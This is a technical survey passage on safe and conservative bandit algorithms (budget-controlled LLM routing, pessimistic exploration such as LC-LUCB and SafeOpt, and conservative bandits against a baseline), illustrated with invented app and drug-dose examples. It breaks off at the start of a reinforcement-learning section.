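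In another test, the quality of the mid-priced model, Mistral-Large, fell by about 18% while its price stayed the same. A router without feedback control detected the decline but overshot the cost target by up to 6.9 times. ParetoBandit kept costs at most about 1% above the target. At the middle budget, it reduced Mistral's share of prompts from 71% to 50%. After the quality recovered, the share rose slowly, reaching only 54% by the end of the test.

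After 20 required trials, it also adopted a good, cheap new model in all 80 runs, within about 142 requests, and it rejected a bad one every time.

The evidence that ParetoBandit routes prompts well is weaker than the evidence that it controls spending. It reached 92% of Gemini's quality at about $0.00023 per request by sending 56% of prompts to the cheapest model and 44% to Mistral. A random split in the same proportions would have reached about 91%, so most of the saving came from using cheaper models and only a little from matching models to prompts.

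The smoothing and the hard ceiling are among the changes that invalidate the usual √T guarantee, and the evidence that the router keeps to its budget is experimental. In the tests, spending never exceeded the target by more than about 4%. All the tests replayed stored answers that another language model had graded, so no feedback was delayed or missing. The target is an average per request, so if traffic doubles, the bill can double too.

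*Adaptive LLM Routing under Budget Constraints* (Panda, Magazine et al., 2025) describes PILOT, a router with a fixed total budget for a known number of queries. PILOT only chooses models that meet a minimum expected quality per dollar, and it raises that minimum as the money runs out. An expensive model may answer a hard question early on, but near the end its expected quality must be much higher relative to its cost. To avoid leaving money unspent, PILOT divides the queries into batches with their own budgets and carries over what remains.

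PILOT has to estimate the cost of each answer before requesting it, because the price per token is public but the number of tokens is unknown until the model finishes. At $10 per million output tokens, an answer of 300 tokens costs $0.003 and one of 3,000 tokens costs $0.03. ParetoBandit's ceiling has the same problem, because it excludes models by their price and a permitted model may still write a long answer. If each call had a fixed price, the router could always stay within a total budget by refusing any call it couldn't afford. Limiting the length of answers gives the same protection. With a maximum of 1,000 output tokens, the output costs at most $0.01, and the router can set that amount aside before it sends the prompt.

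## Exploring from an action known to be safe

A router can't overspend if it sets aside the most an answer could cost before sending the prompt. A learner can apply the same caution to unknown costs by taking an action only if the highest cost consistent with the data is within the limit. Every action it takes is then safe from the first round on, as long as its confidence bounds hold. Getting from the one action it knows to be safe to the others is harder.

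Pacchiano and colleagues combine pessimism about costs with optimism about rewards. In each round, the learner does the following:

1. It computes an upper confidence bound on the cost of every action.
2. It keeps the actions whose upper bound is at most τ.
3. Among these, it takes the action with the highest upper bound on its reward.
4. It observes the reward and the cost, and updates the bounds.

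This pessimistic rule tries only actions that are almost certainly safe, whereas the doubly optimistic algorithm tries any that might be. The set in step 2 is never empty because it always contains the known safe action. In the app, though, it would contain only A. To try anything else, the learner needs either actions that lie between A and the new one, or a limit that applies to the average over a random draw.

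### Small steps towards a higher dose

Drug doses include such intermediate actions. In the earlier dose example, mean side effects at dose x are ax, where a is unknown, and the limit is 0.25. A dose of zero is safe. Suppose the doctor also knows that a is at most 1, so any dose up to 0.25 is safe too. Let the true a be 0.5, and let individual patients' side effects vary around the mean with a standard deviation of 0.1. The doctor treats patients in groups of 100 and always gives the highest dose known to be safe. The table uses a margin of two standard errors and assumes that each estimate of a equals the true value.

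| Patients so far | Margin of error for a | Highest plausible a | Highest permitted dose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| 200 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 300 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The dose approaches the best one, 0.5, from below. Small doses are informative because the same a determines the side effects at every dose, but they are less informative than large ones. The side effects measured in one patient at dose x are ax plus noise, so an estimate of a from that patient has a standard error of 0.1/x. To measure a equally well, the doctor would need 100 times as many patients at a dose of 0.025 as at 0.25.

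How far the first step can go depends on the safety gap τ − c₀, which is the threshold minus the cost of the known safe action. If no action can cost more than 1, the learner can safely go a fraction (τ − c₀)/(1 − c₀) of the way from the safe action towards any other. In the dose example the gap is 0.25, because a dose of zero has no side effects.

Every point between the safe action and any other available action must also be available. This is the star-convexity condition from earlier, and it is weaker than convexity. For example, a doctor who can prescribe any one of ten drugs, at any dose up to its maximum, has a set of actions that is star-convex around "no treatment". The set would be convex only if the doctor could also combine the drugs.

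### LC-LUCB step by step

LC-LUCB ("Linear Constraint Linear UCB") applies the pessimistic rule when each action x is a list of d numerical features. The action's mean reward is θ·x and its mean cost is μ·x, where θ and μ are unknown lists of the same length. The learner is given a safe action x₀, its reward r₀ and its cost c₀.

The algorithm first splits every action into a part along x₀ and a remainder. Because costs are linear and c₀ is known, it can compute the cost of the first part exactly. It needs to estimate only the cost of the remainder, using least squares on all its past observations. It estimates θ the same way, from the rewards.

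Each estimate has a width, which is small if the learner has often taken actions that point in a similar direction. The pessimistic cost of an action is the sum of the known part, the estimated cost of the remainder, and α_c times the width. The optimistic reward is the estimated reward plus α_r times the width. LC-LUCB takes the action with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most τ.

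With ten drugs, the best permitted action is easy to compute. The learner finds the highest permitted dose of each drug, then compares only those ten doses and "no treatment". These are enough because the optimistic reward is convex along the line from x₀ to any other action, so it is highest at one of the two ends. Pacchiano and colleagues warn that finding the best permitted action can be intractable for a general convex set of actions.

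### Why the reward bounds have to be wider

Setting both α_c and α_r to 1 would give ordinary confidence bounds, and the learner could get stuck on a worse action. Suppose drug 1 reliably helps 40% of patients. Drug 2 would help 70% at its full dose, compared with 10% for no treatment, but the cost bounds so far permit only 30% of that dose. At this dose drug 2 helps 28% of patients, so a learner that compares the drugs at their permitted doses chooses drug 1. It then never collects the data that would permit higher doses of drug 2.

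The usual argument for optimism fails here because it assumes that the best action is among those the learner may choose. LC-LUCB repairs it by widening the reward bounds, and the proof shows by how much. Let g be the safety gap, Δ the difference in reward between the best action and the safe one, and w the width for the best action. With α_c = 1, the pessimistic cost of the best action is at most τ + 2w. The learner may therefore go at least a fraction

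γ = g/(g + 2w)

of the way from the safe action to the best one. This scaled-back action earns (1 − γ)Δ less than the best action. Its optimistic reward exceeds its true reward by at least γ(α_r − 1)w. The extra optimism covers the loss if

γ(α_r − 1)w ≥ (1 − γ)Δ.

Since (1 − γ)/γ = 2w/g, the width cancels out, and the condition becomes α_r ≥ 1 + 2Δ/g. The learner doesn't know Δ, but rewards are at most 1, so it can use

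α_r = 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀).

The optimistic reward of the chosen action is then at least the true reward of the best action, and the learner keeps exploring towards the best action. With A's figures, α_r would be 1 + 2 × 0.70/0.05 = 29, so the reward bounds would be 29 times as wide as usual. If the company knew that no message has a click rate above 0.60, it could replace 1 − r₀ with 0.30, and α_r would fall to 13.

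### Mixing in an untested message

The app has no action halfway between A and B, but it can send B to a random share p of users and A to the rest. As explained earlier, this satisfies a limit on the policy's expected cost. If u is the upper bound on B's opt-out rate, the largest safe share is

p = (τ − c₀)/(u − c₀),

up to a maximum of 1. This is the same formula as for a step towards a new dose, with a share of users in place of a share of the dose.

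| Upper bound on the opt-out rate | Share of users who may receive the message |
| --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 5.3% |
| 0.40 | 14% |
| 0.20 | 33% |
| 0.12 | 71% |
| 0.10 | 100% |

B's upper bound under the simple 95% formula falls to 0.40 after about 18 sends and to 0.10 after about 4,600. If the app tests only B, it reaches 4,600 sends after about 6,400 users, because the share grows along the way. Bounds that are valid for repeated checks are wider, so a real app would need more sends.

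The users who receive the untested message bear the risk. Even if every one of the first 5.3% opted out, the average would still be within the limit, so the limit does not protect them.

Learning more can increase the number of users at risk. With no information about C, the app may send it to 5.3% of users. Once C's opt-out rate is known to be 0.25, the app may send C to 25% of users and A to the rest, because it no longer has to allow for a higher rate.

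For unrelated actions, the rule is called OPB ("Optimistic Pessimistic Bandit"). In each round, it finds the action probabilities that give the highest optimistic reward while keeping the average pessimistic cost at or below τ. This is a small linear programme that always has an optimal solution using at most two actions. With m limits, such as one on opt-outs and one on complaints, there is an optimal solution using at most m + 1 actions. The regret bound then depends on the smallest of the m safety gaps. If actions change later states, the learner has to mix whole policies rather than single actions.

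Even with pessimistic cost estimates, the app may get fewer clicks while it explores than it would with A. Limiting that loss is a separate problem.

### What a small safety gap costs

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret of LC-LUCB is at most

(1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) × d√T.

For K actions, OPB has the same multiplier, with √(KT) in place of d√T. In the app, r₀ is 0.30 and the gap is 0.05, so the multiplier is 15. If A's opt-out rate were 0.095, the gap would be 0.005 and the multiplier 141. Pacchiano and colleagues' bound grows with the ratio (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀), so it is a slip when they write at one point that learning becomes harder as the ratio gets smaller.

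A safe action with a low reward can be a better starting point than one with a small gap. Suppose nobody opts out if the app sends nothing. "Send nothing" then has a reward of 0 and a gap of 0.10, which gives a multiplier of 11. That is slightly better than 15 and much better than 141, although the app earns no clicks from users it doesn't message.

These multipliers describe a worst case, and the guarantee is weak for the app once its constants and logarithms are included. For three messages, a million users and a failure probability of 0.05, the theorem for OPB bounds the regret at about 1.6 million clicks. Always sending A would lose only about 212,000 clicks compared with the best mixture. The guarantee is better than this loss only beyond about 70 million users.

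The results looked better in simulations. In ten dimensions, with ten lines of actions leading away from a safe action, LC-LUCB stayed within the limit and had less regret than Safe-LTS, an earlier method based on Thompson sampling. For OPB, the researchers used four actions, the first of them known to be safe, with rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 and costs of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. Regret rose as they lowered the threshold from 0.8 to 0.2. The fourth action was the best choice throughout, so the smaller gap must have caused the rise. But the smallest gap was 0.2, four times the app's, and each result is an average of only ten runs.

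Part of the cost of a small gap is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that any algorithm that satisfies the limit must in some cases have regret on the order of

max( √(KT), (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)² ).

The proof compares two worlds in which one action's cost is either twice the gap above the limit or one gap below it. These costs are only three gaps apart, so telling the worlds apart takes on the order of 1/(τ − c₀)² trials. In the world where the action is over the limit, each of these trials loses some reward. With A's reward, the second term is 280 for a gap of 0.05 and 28,000 for a gap of 0.005, ignoring constants. For three actions and a million rounds, √(KT) is about 1,700, so the second term adds nothing to the lower bound at the larger gap but raises it 16-fold at the smaller one.

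In the upper bound, a small gap increases the factor that multiplies √T, but in the lower bound the gap appears only in a separate term that doesn't grow with T. When rewards come from a fixed distribution, these results don't show which bound is closer to the truth, and the researchers leave open whether the square in the lower bound is right.

The learner doesn't need to know r₀ and c₀ in advance if it knows that the action is safe. It can first repeat that action until it has measured both. This adds regret on the order of (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)², times a logarithmic factor, because a small gap between c₀ and τ also takes longer to measure.

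### SafeOpt and smooth functions

Linearity lets the learner infer the outcome of a distant action from nearby ones. A weaker assumption is that similar actions have similar outcomes. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses this assumption to tune a system by trying one setting after another. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes the task as finding the maximum of an unknown function while trying only settings that keep it above a threshold, and notes that this is hopeless without some restriction on the function.

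SafeOpt models the function as a Gaussian process, which gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every setting. The uncertainty is small near settings that the learner has already tried. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), the settings are the parameters of a controller for a drone with four rotors. The search starts from parameters that are known to be safe, and each iteration has three steps:

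1. Work out which settings are safe, given the data so far.
2. Among these, find the settings that might be the best and the ones that might enlarge the safe set.
3. Test whichever of them is the most uncertain.

The original SafeOpt method enlarges the safe set using a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the function can change. Suppose performance must not fall below 0.5, its lower bound at the current setting is 0.8, and it can change by at most 2 per unit. Then all settings within 0.15 of the current one are safe. If the lower bound were exactly 0.5, no new setting could be shown to be safe, so SafeOpt needs a safety gap, as LC-LUCB does.

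A wrong constant makes the method unsafe. If performance could change by 4 per unit, it might be as low as 0.2 at a setting that SafeOpt classifies as safe. The quadrotor paper notes that the constant is another parameter to tune in practice. Some popular versions leave it out and rely on the Gaussian process alone. They don't require a guess about how steep the function is, but their safety depends on whether the Gaussian process describes the real function well.

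SafeOpt also can't cross an unsafe region to reach safe settings on the other side. According to *GoSafe* (2021), SafeOpt finds the best setting, to within a chosen precision, among those connected to the initial safe set. If settings from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.6 to 1 are safe, and the drone crashes anywhere in between, a search that starts at 0.1 never reaches 0.8.

SafeOpt assumes that a test doesn't change later states. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) says this restriction allows simpler algorithms and stronger guarantees. The assumption fits a drone that starts each test flight in the same condition better than a patient who still has yesterday's dose in the blood.

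### Limiting the side effects that occur

The limits described so far apply to mean costs, but Dragazis and Pacchiano use the same combination of optimism and pessimism to limit the toxicity that each patient actually experiences. They assume a known curve that converts a dose into a share of the full effect. This share multiplies both the mean toxicity and the random variation around it.

A bound on the toxicity of the full dose is enough to calculate a safe first dose. For the patients described earlier, the full dose had a mean toxicity of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and at most 5% of patients may exceed the limit of 0.5. If the doctor knows only that the mean is at most 1, the first patient may receive about 34% of the full effect. Once the doctor learns that the mean is 0.4, the permitted share rises to about 56%.

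With normally distributed toxicity, 69% would have been safe. The method stops at 56% because it assumes only a limit on how widely toxicity varies, not the exact distribution. The benefit lost between 56% and 69% doesn't count as regret, because the researchers compare the learner with the best dose that passes the same cautious test.

Their model also makes small doses unusually informative. Because the random variation shrinks in proportion to the effect, the learner can divide each observation by the share and get an equally precise reading from any dose above zero. In the linear dose example, by contrast, a tenth of the dose needed 100 times as many patients. Real doses probably lie in between, since the error of a blood test doesn't shrink with the dose.

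### More general cost functions

Many costs are neither linear in an action's features nor functions of a single dose. Pacchiano and colleagues extend their method to such costs, but only for a limit on the policy's expected cost. With a general cost function, the learner may never be able to explore some safe actions safely, because no smaller step leads towards them. It therefore has to mix the new action with the known safe action, as in OPB. The regret bound grows with the eluder dimension, which, as described in the previous section, measures how long a learner's predictions can keep turning out wrong.

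Hu and colleagues avoid the eluder dimension by using ordinary regression on the stored data. Their algorithm fits one function to all past costs, then keeps every function in a chosen class whose predictions for the past actions are close to the fitted function's. A policy is permitted if its expected cost is at most τ under every remaining function.

Among the permitted policies, the algorithm chooses the one with the highest sum of three terms:

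- the predicted reward,
- a bonus for actions that past policies would rarely have chosen for this kind of user, and
- a bonus for disagreement among the remaining cost functions, divided by the safety gap.

The last bonus serves the same purpose as the wider reward bounds in LC-LUCB, which is to keep the learner trying actions that it can so far take only rarely. For classes of functions that are not too complex, regret grows like √T, and the factor 1/(τ − c₀) multiplies only the part of the regret that comes from estimating costs. The limit holds for each context separately, so low costs for patient users can't offset high costs for easily annoyed ones. A single sampled action can still exceed the limit, as with any limit on a policy.

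The class of cost functions has to be closed under averaging. A company that believed its users were either tolerant or easily annoyed would also have to consider every blend of the two. The researchers give an example showing that no general guarantee of sublinear regret is possible without this or a similar condition. The condition already keeps the eluder dimension small for costs, so the improvement over the earlier bound is only logarithmic for them. The improvement is larger for rewards, which don't need the condition.

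A more practical difficulty is that the safe action must have the same known cost in every context. In the example, message A has an opt-out rate of 0.05 for everyone. If 0.05 were only an average and night-shift workers opted out at a rate of 0.12, the app would break the limit for them by sending the supposedly safe message.

### When an adversary chooses the rewards

Costs may stay the same while rewards change unpredictably, for instance because users' interests follow the news. The learner can then handle safety separately from reward, as Sridharan and Yoo do for linear costs. As in their method for cumulative limits, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action that might be safe, but the learner then scales it back towards zero until it is certain to be safe.

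Scaling back loses reward, but it happens only when the learner is uncertain about the cost. With slack b in the limit, the reward lost in a round is at most a constant times the remaining uncertainty about the cost of the action taken, divided by b. Each loss therefore comes with a useful observation, which explains the √T regret mentioned earlier. The best previous method for this problem had regret of order T^(2/3). Unlike the app, this learner sees all the rewards after each round.

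*Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (Genalti, Stradi and colleagues, 2025) studies unrelated actions when the learner sees only the outcome of the action it takes. Its algorithm, SOLB, mixes the strategy that an ordinary learner would choose with a known safe one. If the ordinary learner would send B to everyone while B's upper bound is 0.40, SOLB sends B to 14% of users and A to the rest.

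The regret bound has two parts. One depends on how much worse the safe strategy is than the best one, and the other on how much reward even the best strategy misses. With three messages, a million users and a margin of 0.05, the first part is about 12,000 clicks if A is 0.20 worse than the best strategy in every round, and about 600 if it is 0.01 worse, ignoring constants and logarithms. Safe learning therefore loses fewer clicks when the baseline is good. However, the main bound leaves out a term that appears in a lemma in the proof, K/ρ⁶ for a margin of ρ. This term hardly grows with T, but for the app it is 192 million, far more than the number of users, so the guarantee is of no use there.

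Genalti and colleagues also prove that the first part must include √T divided by the margin. The √T term therefore grows as the margin shrinks when an adversary chooses the rewards. Whether it also does so when rewards come from a fixed distribution is still an open question. They assume that the learner starts with the safest possible strategy, while Zuo and Stradi let it start from any strictly safe policy.

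## Conservative exploration against a baseline

A company that tests new messages may worry less about opt-outs than about losing clicks while the app learns. Message A earns 0.30 clicks per user, and the company might allow experiments as long as total clicks never fall far below what A alone would have earned. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, turned this kind of demand into a constraint. Let μ₀ be the baseline's mean reward and α the share of it that the operator can afford to lose. In every round t, the learner must satisfy

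μ(a₁) + … + μ(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t.

With α = 0.10, the app must at all times have averaged at least 0.27 expected clicks per user.

This constraint does not count opt-outs. Message C has a click rate of 0.60, so each send of C puts the app another 0.33 clicks above the line, and the constraint allows the learner to settle on C. Surplus clicks from earlier rounds can also offset later shortfalls. After 1,000 sends of A, the app is 30 clicks above the line and could send the next 111 users a message that nobody clicks without violating the constraint.

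The constraint therefore protects the operator's running total, not the person affected by a given round. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) lists health care and investment as applications, but cumulative limits like this one suit money better than patients. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter version, in which every action must earn at least (1 − α) times the baseline's reward. Under that rule, the app could not try B until B's click rate was known to be at least 0.27.

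### Nine rounds of A for one trial

Wu and colleagues treat the distance above the line as a budget. Each time the app sends A, it adds 0.30 − 0.27 = 0.03 clicks to the budget. A new message might get no clicks, so the app must have 0.27 in the budget before it tries one. That takes nine rounds of A, so the first trial can come in round ten. In general, the wait is (1 − α)/α rounds whatever the baseline's click rate, which is 19 rounds for α = 0.05 and 99 for α = 0.01.

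Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, does the following in each round:

1. It finds the action with the highest upper confidence bound on its reward, as ordinary UCB does.
2. It adds up the rewards of all rounds so far and of the proposed action, using the lower confidence bound for every action except the baseline.
3. If this total is on or above the line, it takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the baseline action.

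The second step uses current bounds for old rounds too, so good results free up budget that earlier caution had tied up. Suppose the app tests only B and half the recipients click. With the simple 95% formula, the app needs this many rounds of A in total before it can send B again:

| Sends of B so far | Lower bound on B's click rate | Rounds of A needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 36 |
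| 8 | 0.02 | 76 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 52 |
| 35 | 0.27 | 0 |

The app never needs more than 76 rounds of A, which yield about 15 fewer clicks than sending B would. After 35 sends, B's lower bound is above 0.27, so the app can keep sending B without more rounds of A. These counts would be higher with bounds that allow for repeated checks.

### What caution adds to regret

The obvious alternative, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, is to build up the budget first and then learn without the constraint. The app would send A until its budget covered the worst total loss of an ordinary learner. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that loss is √(KT) for K new messages and T users, or about 1,400 clicks for two new messages and a million users. The budget grows by 0.03 clicks each time the app sends A, so the app would have to send A to about the first 47,000 users.

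Conservative UCB has the regret of an ordinary learner plus a term of order K/(αμ₀), which is 67 for the app, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid a penalty of this order in the worst case, even if the constraint applies only to the final total. The penalty is smaller when the baseline is nearly the best action and most alternatives are clearly worse, because the learner soon discards those alternatives and loses little when it plays the baseline.

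Their simulations used a baseline with a mean reward of 0.5, one better action at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4, and averaged each result over about 4,000 runs. With α = 0.10, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as ordinary UCB. Another algorithm, Unbalanced MOSS, had low regret but broke the constraint in early rounds. The test was fairly mild, since the worst actions were only 0.05 below the required average and one baseline round made up for one bad choice.

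An allowance of 10% also grows with the number of users, reaching 30,000 clicks for a million users. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) instead limits the expected loss against the baseline to an amount that grows like the logarithm of T. Its baseline is a random mixture that covers the available actions, so using it, unlike sending A, also provides data on the alternatives.

### From single messages to contexts

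In practice, the baseline is usually a policy that chooses different actions in different contexts. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to such policies, assuming rewards are linear in an action's features. Its algorithm, CLUCB, checks whether total reward would stay above the required minimum under every set of weights that fits the data.

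CLUCB provably uses the baseline only a limited number of times, however long it runs, so the regret from caution doesn't grow with T. That limit can still be very large. With four features, A's figures, a failure probability of 0.05 and values of at most 1 for the other constants, the bound in the proof allows about 47 million baseline rounds.

CLUCB did much better in simulations with 100 actions and four features, with results averaged over 1,000 runs of 40,000 rounds. The baseline was the tenth-best action. CLUCB began by playing the baseline, for fewer rounds when α was larger, and its regret per round then approached that of the unconstrained version. CLUCB never broke the constraint, while the unconstrained version broke it in many of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when α was small.

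Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025), in *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, dropped the assumption of linearity. Their C-SquareCB uses any regression method that predicts well, such as a neural network, and chooses actions by "inverse gap weighting". The probability of each action other than the one with the best prediction is

1 / (K + γ × gap),

where the gap is how much worse its prediction is and γ controls exploration. The action with the best prediction gets the remaining probability. If the predicted click rates are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60 and γ = 100, the app draws A with probability 3%, B with 8% and C with 89%. It sends the message it has drawn only if that passes a safety test, and otherwise falls back on the baseline.

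The paper measures performance by a cost to minimize, which for the app would be the share of users who don't click. Total cost must stay below (1 + α) times the baseline's, so α limits the relative increase in cost rather than the relative loss of clicks. A's cost is 0.70, so α = 0.10 permits an average cost of 0.77. The click rate could then fall from 0.30 to 0.23, a loss of 23% of A's clicks.

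The safety test adds up predicted costs and a margin for prediction error. As printed, the margin depends only on the number of earlier exploratory rounds, so it is zero for the first exploratory round. The test for that round therefore relies on an untrained prediction, and a wrong prediction can break the constraint immediately. Including the proposed round in the count would fix this problem. After one exploratory round, the margin is at least 37 for δ = 0.05. Each send of A adds 0.07 to the budget in this version, so the second exploratory round could happen only after more than 500 rounds of A.

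With a neural network, regret is of order √(KT), plus a term of order K log T that caution adds. The paper summarizes the second term as K/α, but the full bound also divides it by the baseline's loss and by the gap between the baseline and the best policy. A second algorithm, C-FastCB, replaces T in the main term with the best policy's total loss, which makes the bound smaller when that policy rarely fails.

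Deb and colleagues tested both algorithms on classification datasets, treating each class as an action. A correct choice had a loss of 0.01 and a wrong one a loss of 1. Over 5,000 rounds on six datasets, both had lower regret than a linear conservative method. In a separate comparison on four datasets, both satisfied the constraint, while versions without the safety test violated it in some rounds. But the baseline always chose the same class. With ten equally common classes, such a baseline is right 10% of the time, and at α = 0.10 a learner could satisfy the constraint by being right about 1% of the time.

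### Learning from preferences

People often find it easier to choose between two items than to rate one. In a "dueling bandit", the learner shows two items and observes only which one the user prefers. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee adapted the baseline constraint to this case in *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026). They assume that every item has a hidden utility and that the difference between two items' utilities determines how often the user prefers one to the other.

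An item's score is its probability of beating the best available item, so the best item has a score of 1/2. The total score must stay above (1 − α) times the baseline's total, and each round counts only the better of the two items shown. Showing a pair that contains the baseline item therefore never violates this constraint, even if the other item is a harmful answer.

CLUCB's safety test doesn't work when the feedback consists of comparisons. Adding the same number to every utility changes no comparison, so the learner may never be able to tell from the data how high the utilities are. The lower bound on total utility can then remain too low to allow exploration. Deb and colleagues give an example in which this leads to linear regret even though the learner knows the baseline's utilities exactly. Their algorithm for linear utilities, MaxInP-BC, avoids the problem by bounding only differences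 in utility from the best item.

When MaxInP-BC falls back on the baseline, it shows the baseline item beside the promising item whose comparison with it is the most uncertain, so it keeps learning while it rebuilds its budget. It would learn nothing from showing the baseline item beside itself, because the result would be random.

The additional regret again does not depend on T, but it grows like 1/α² and depends strongly on the range of utilities. With ten features, α = 0.05, utilities that differ by at most 4, and a baseline at most 1 below the best item, the additional regret is about 1.8 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms.

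Each simulation had 10,000 rounds and 50 random instances. The safety ratio, the learner's total score divided by the baseline's, must stay above 1 − α.

| | Linear utilities | General utilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features, items per round | 10, 50 | 5, 40 |
| Required ratio | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Lowest ratio, unconstrained | 0.839 | 0.862 |
| Lowest ratio, conservative | 0.991 | 1.014 |
| Regret, conservative vs unconstrained | 1.39 times | 2.69 times |
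| Regret, baseline only vs conservative | 3.5 times | 2.47 times |

The unconstrained learners were below the required ratio for roughly the first 100 and 190 rounds. When the constraint was loose, the conservative algorithm for general utilities matched or beat its unconstrained counterpart. The ratios are averages over the 50 instances, so individual runs could have had lower ratios. The researchers also tuned the algorithms outside the range the theory covers. For linear utilities, the conservative version used confidence bounds 5% as wide as the theorem requires.

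### When the baseline is harmful

Suppose the company had been sending C all along. The baseline averages 0.60 clicks, so with α = 0.10 the app must average at least 0.54. B averages only 0.50, so over a long run the app can send B to at most 60% of users and must send C to the rest. At that split, the average opt-out rate is about 0.15. If the company also wanted an average opt-out rate of at most 0.10, no policy could meet both limits, because the best mixture of B and C within the opt-out limit averages about 0.51 clicks.

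*Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints* (2019) applies the baseline comparison to a separate safety measure instead of the reward. The app would compare its total opt-outs with the baseline's. If A is the baseline and the app may exceed A's opt-outs by 10%, it can send B to about 17% of users. If C is the baseline, the same rule permits an opt-out rate of 0.275, which none of the three messages exceeds. A relative limit like this allows at least as much harm as the baseline causes, so a company that knows its baseline is harmful needs an absolute limit.

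### When the baseline's performance is unknown or changing

A company may also not know exactly how well its baseline performs. In that case, Wu and colleagues set the required total using the upper confidence bound on the baseline's reward, and the order of the regret stays the same. CLUCB2, Kazerouni and colleagues' algorithm for this case, also keeps the main regret rate.

Cheng (2026) points out in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* that bounding the two rewards separately can make the learner far too cautious. Suppose the app knows only that A's click rate is between 0.25 and 0.35. Taking the worst case for the proposed message and the best case for the baseline gives 0.25 − 0.9 × 0.35 = −0.065, so A would fail a test against itself. But A has only one click rate, so the true difference is 10% of that rate, which is at least 0.025.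 Cheng's method bounds the difference directly, and it can also reassess earlier rounds with new data.

Cheng compared the tests in simulations with linear rewards, 32 candidate actions per round and α = 0.05. Each run had 20 past observations and 200 new rounds. The table gives the share of rounds in which the learner fell back on the baseline, averaged over 256 runs.

| Test | Past data on varied actions | Past data on the baseline only |
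| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate bounds | 88.2% | 94.1% |
| Separate bounds, earlier rounds reassessed | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Bound on the difference | 19.4% | 91.8% |
| Bound on the difference, earlier rounds reassessed | 0.5% | 12.1% |

A long record of the baseline is thus much less useful than its size suggests. Kazerouni and colleagues make the same point about linear rewards, where baseline data may determine the unknown weights only in the directions the baseline has explored. In Cheng's tests, none of the conservative methods broke the constraint, while an unconstrained learner broke it in 16.4% of the runs that had only baseline data.

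If rewards drift, even the baseline can stop being safe. Suppose A's click rate falls from 0.30 to 0.20 because users have grown tired of it, but the company still requires 0.27. Each send of A now uses up an average of 0.07 clicks from the budget. An app that had saved 30 clicks would fall below the requirement after about 430 more users, even if it sent only A.

The company could instead require 90% of what A would earn today. A would always meet that requirement, but the app can measure A's current rate only by continuing to send it, and its old data on B may be out of date too. Wu and colleagues study a version of the problem with adversarial rewards, in which only the alternatives change and the baseline's reward is fixed. Even so, the penalty for caution rises to order K/(αμ₀)², about 2,200 for the app instead of 67.

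*When May a Bandit Leave Its Anchor?* (Cheng, 2026) addresses changing rewards with a method that limits the probability that the learner departs from its baseline, under a stated model. The method forces no exploration, and its average rank in replay tests was 9.72 among 17 methods. The study doesn't establish that the method works when rewards drift, and it leaves regret guarantees for changing rewards to future work.

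### Imitation before deployment

Microsoft's Personalizer, a service that chose content for websites and apps, had an "apprentice mode" in which the learner could not affect users. The application sent the service a list of possible items, with its own choice first. The service always returned that choice while its model learned to predict it.

A developer could use this to check whether the connection worked and whether the data about users and items could explain existing decisions. Microsoft warned that this might fail when human editors picked the items, because their reasons might not appear in the data. Replaying about 50,000 past events might be enough for the model to match the existing system 60–80% of the time.

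Apprentice mode could not show whether another item would have been better. According to Microsoft's *Configure the Personalizer learning behavior*, rewards had no effect on training in this mode, so the model copied decisions without learning from their results. If an application always sent A, a perfect apprentice would do the same. Microsoft says the apprentice could never exceed the existing system's performance.

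The risk to users began when the operator switched to online mode, in which the model chose the items and explored. One Microsoft page recommended switching at a match of 60–80%, the other at 75–85%. Neither range guarantees that a constraint like Wu and colleagues' will hold. If the model chose A for 80% of users and a message that nobody clicks for the rest, the app would earn 0.24 clicks per user, which is below the 0.27 that α = 0.10 requires.

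Online learning can bring gains that imitation cannot. Agarwal and Langford, of Microsoft Research, report that clicks on the MSN news site rose by 26% after Microsoft deployed a contextual bandit there in January 2016. Microsoft stopped letting customers create new Personalizer resources on 20 September 2023 and scheduled the service's retirement for 1 October 2026. It recommended its open-source learning-loop project as a replacement.

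Other researchers have sought a more gradual move from imitation to exploration. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a safe policy to decide how far a new one may depart from it, given the level of risk the operator accepts. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) starts from logged data and deals with items the old system never showed. Its first method kept performance above a threshold but explored little. Its second method relaxes the safety term over several deployments, so the system can show more new items as it collects data on them.

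## Reinforcement learning, where actions change later states

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the learner has to find out both the constraint cost of its actions and which states they lead to. The cautious bandit methods still work, but the learner must bound the cost of whole policies, which takes far more data.

### A harmless step towards a costly state

Suppose the app deals with each user for two days, and a user who dismisses messages unread counts as annoyed. The figures are again invented:

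| User's state | What the app does | What the user does next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calm | sends one message | stays calm |
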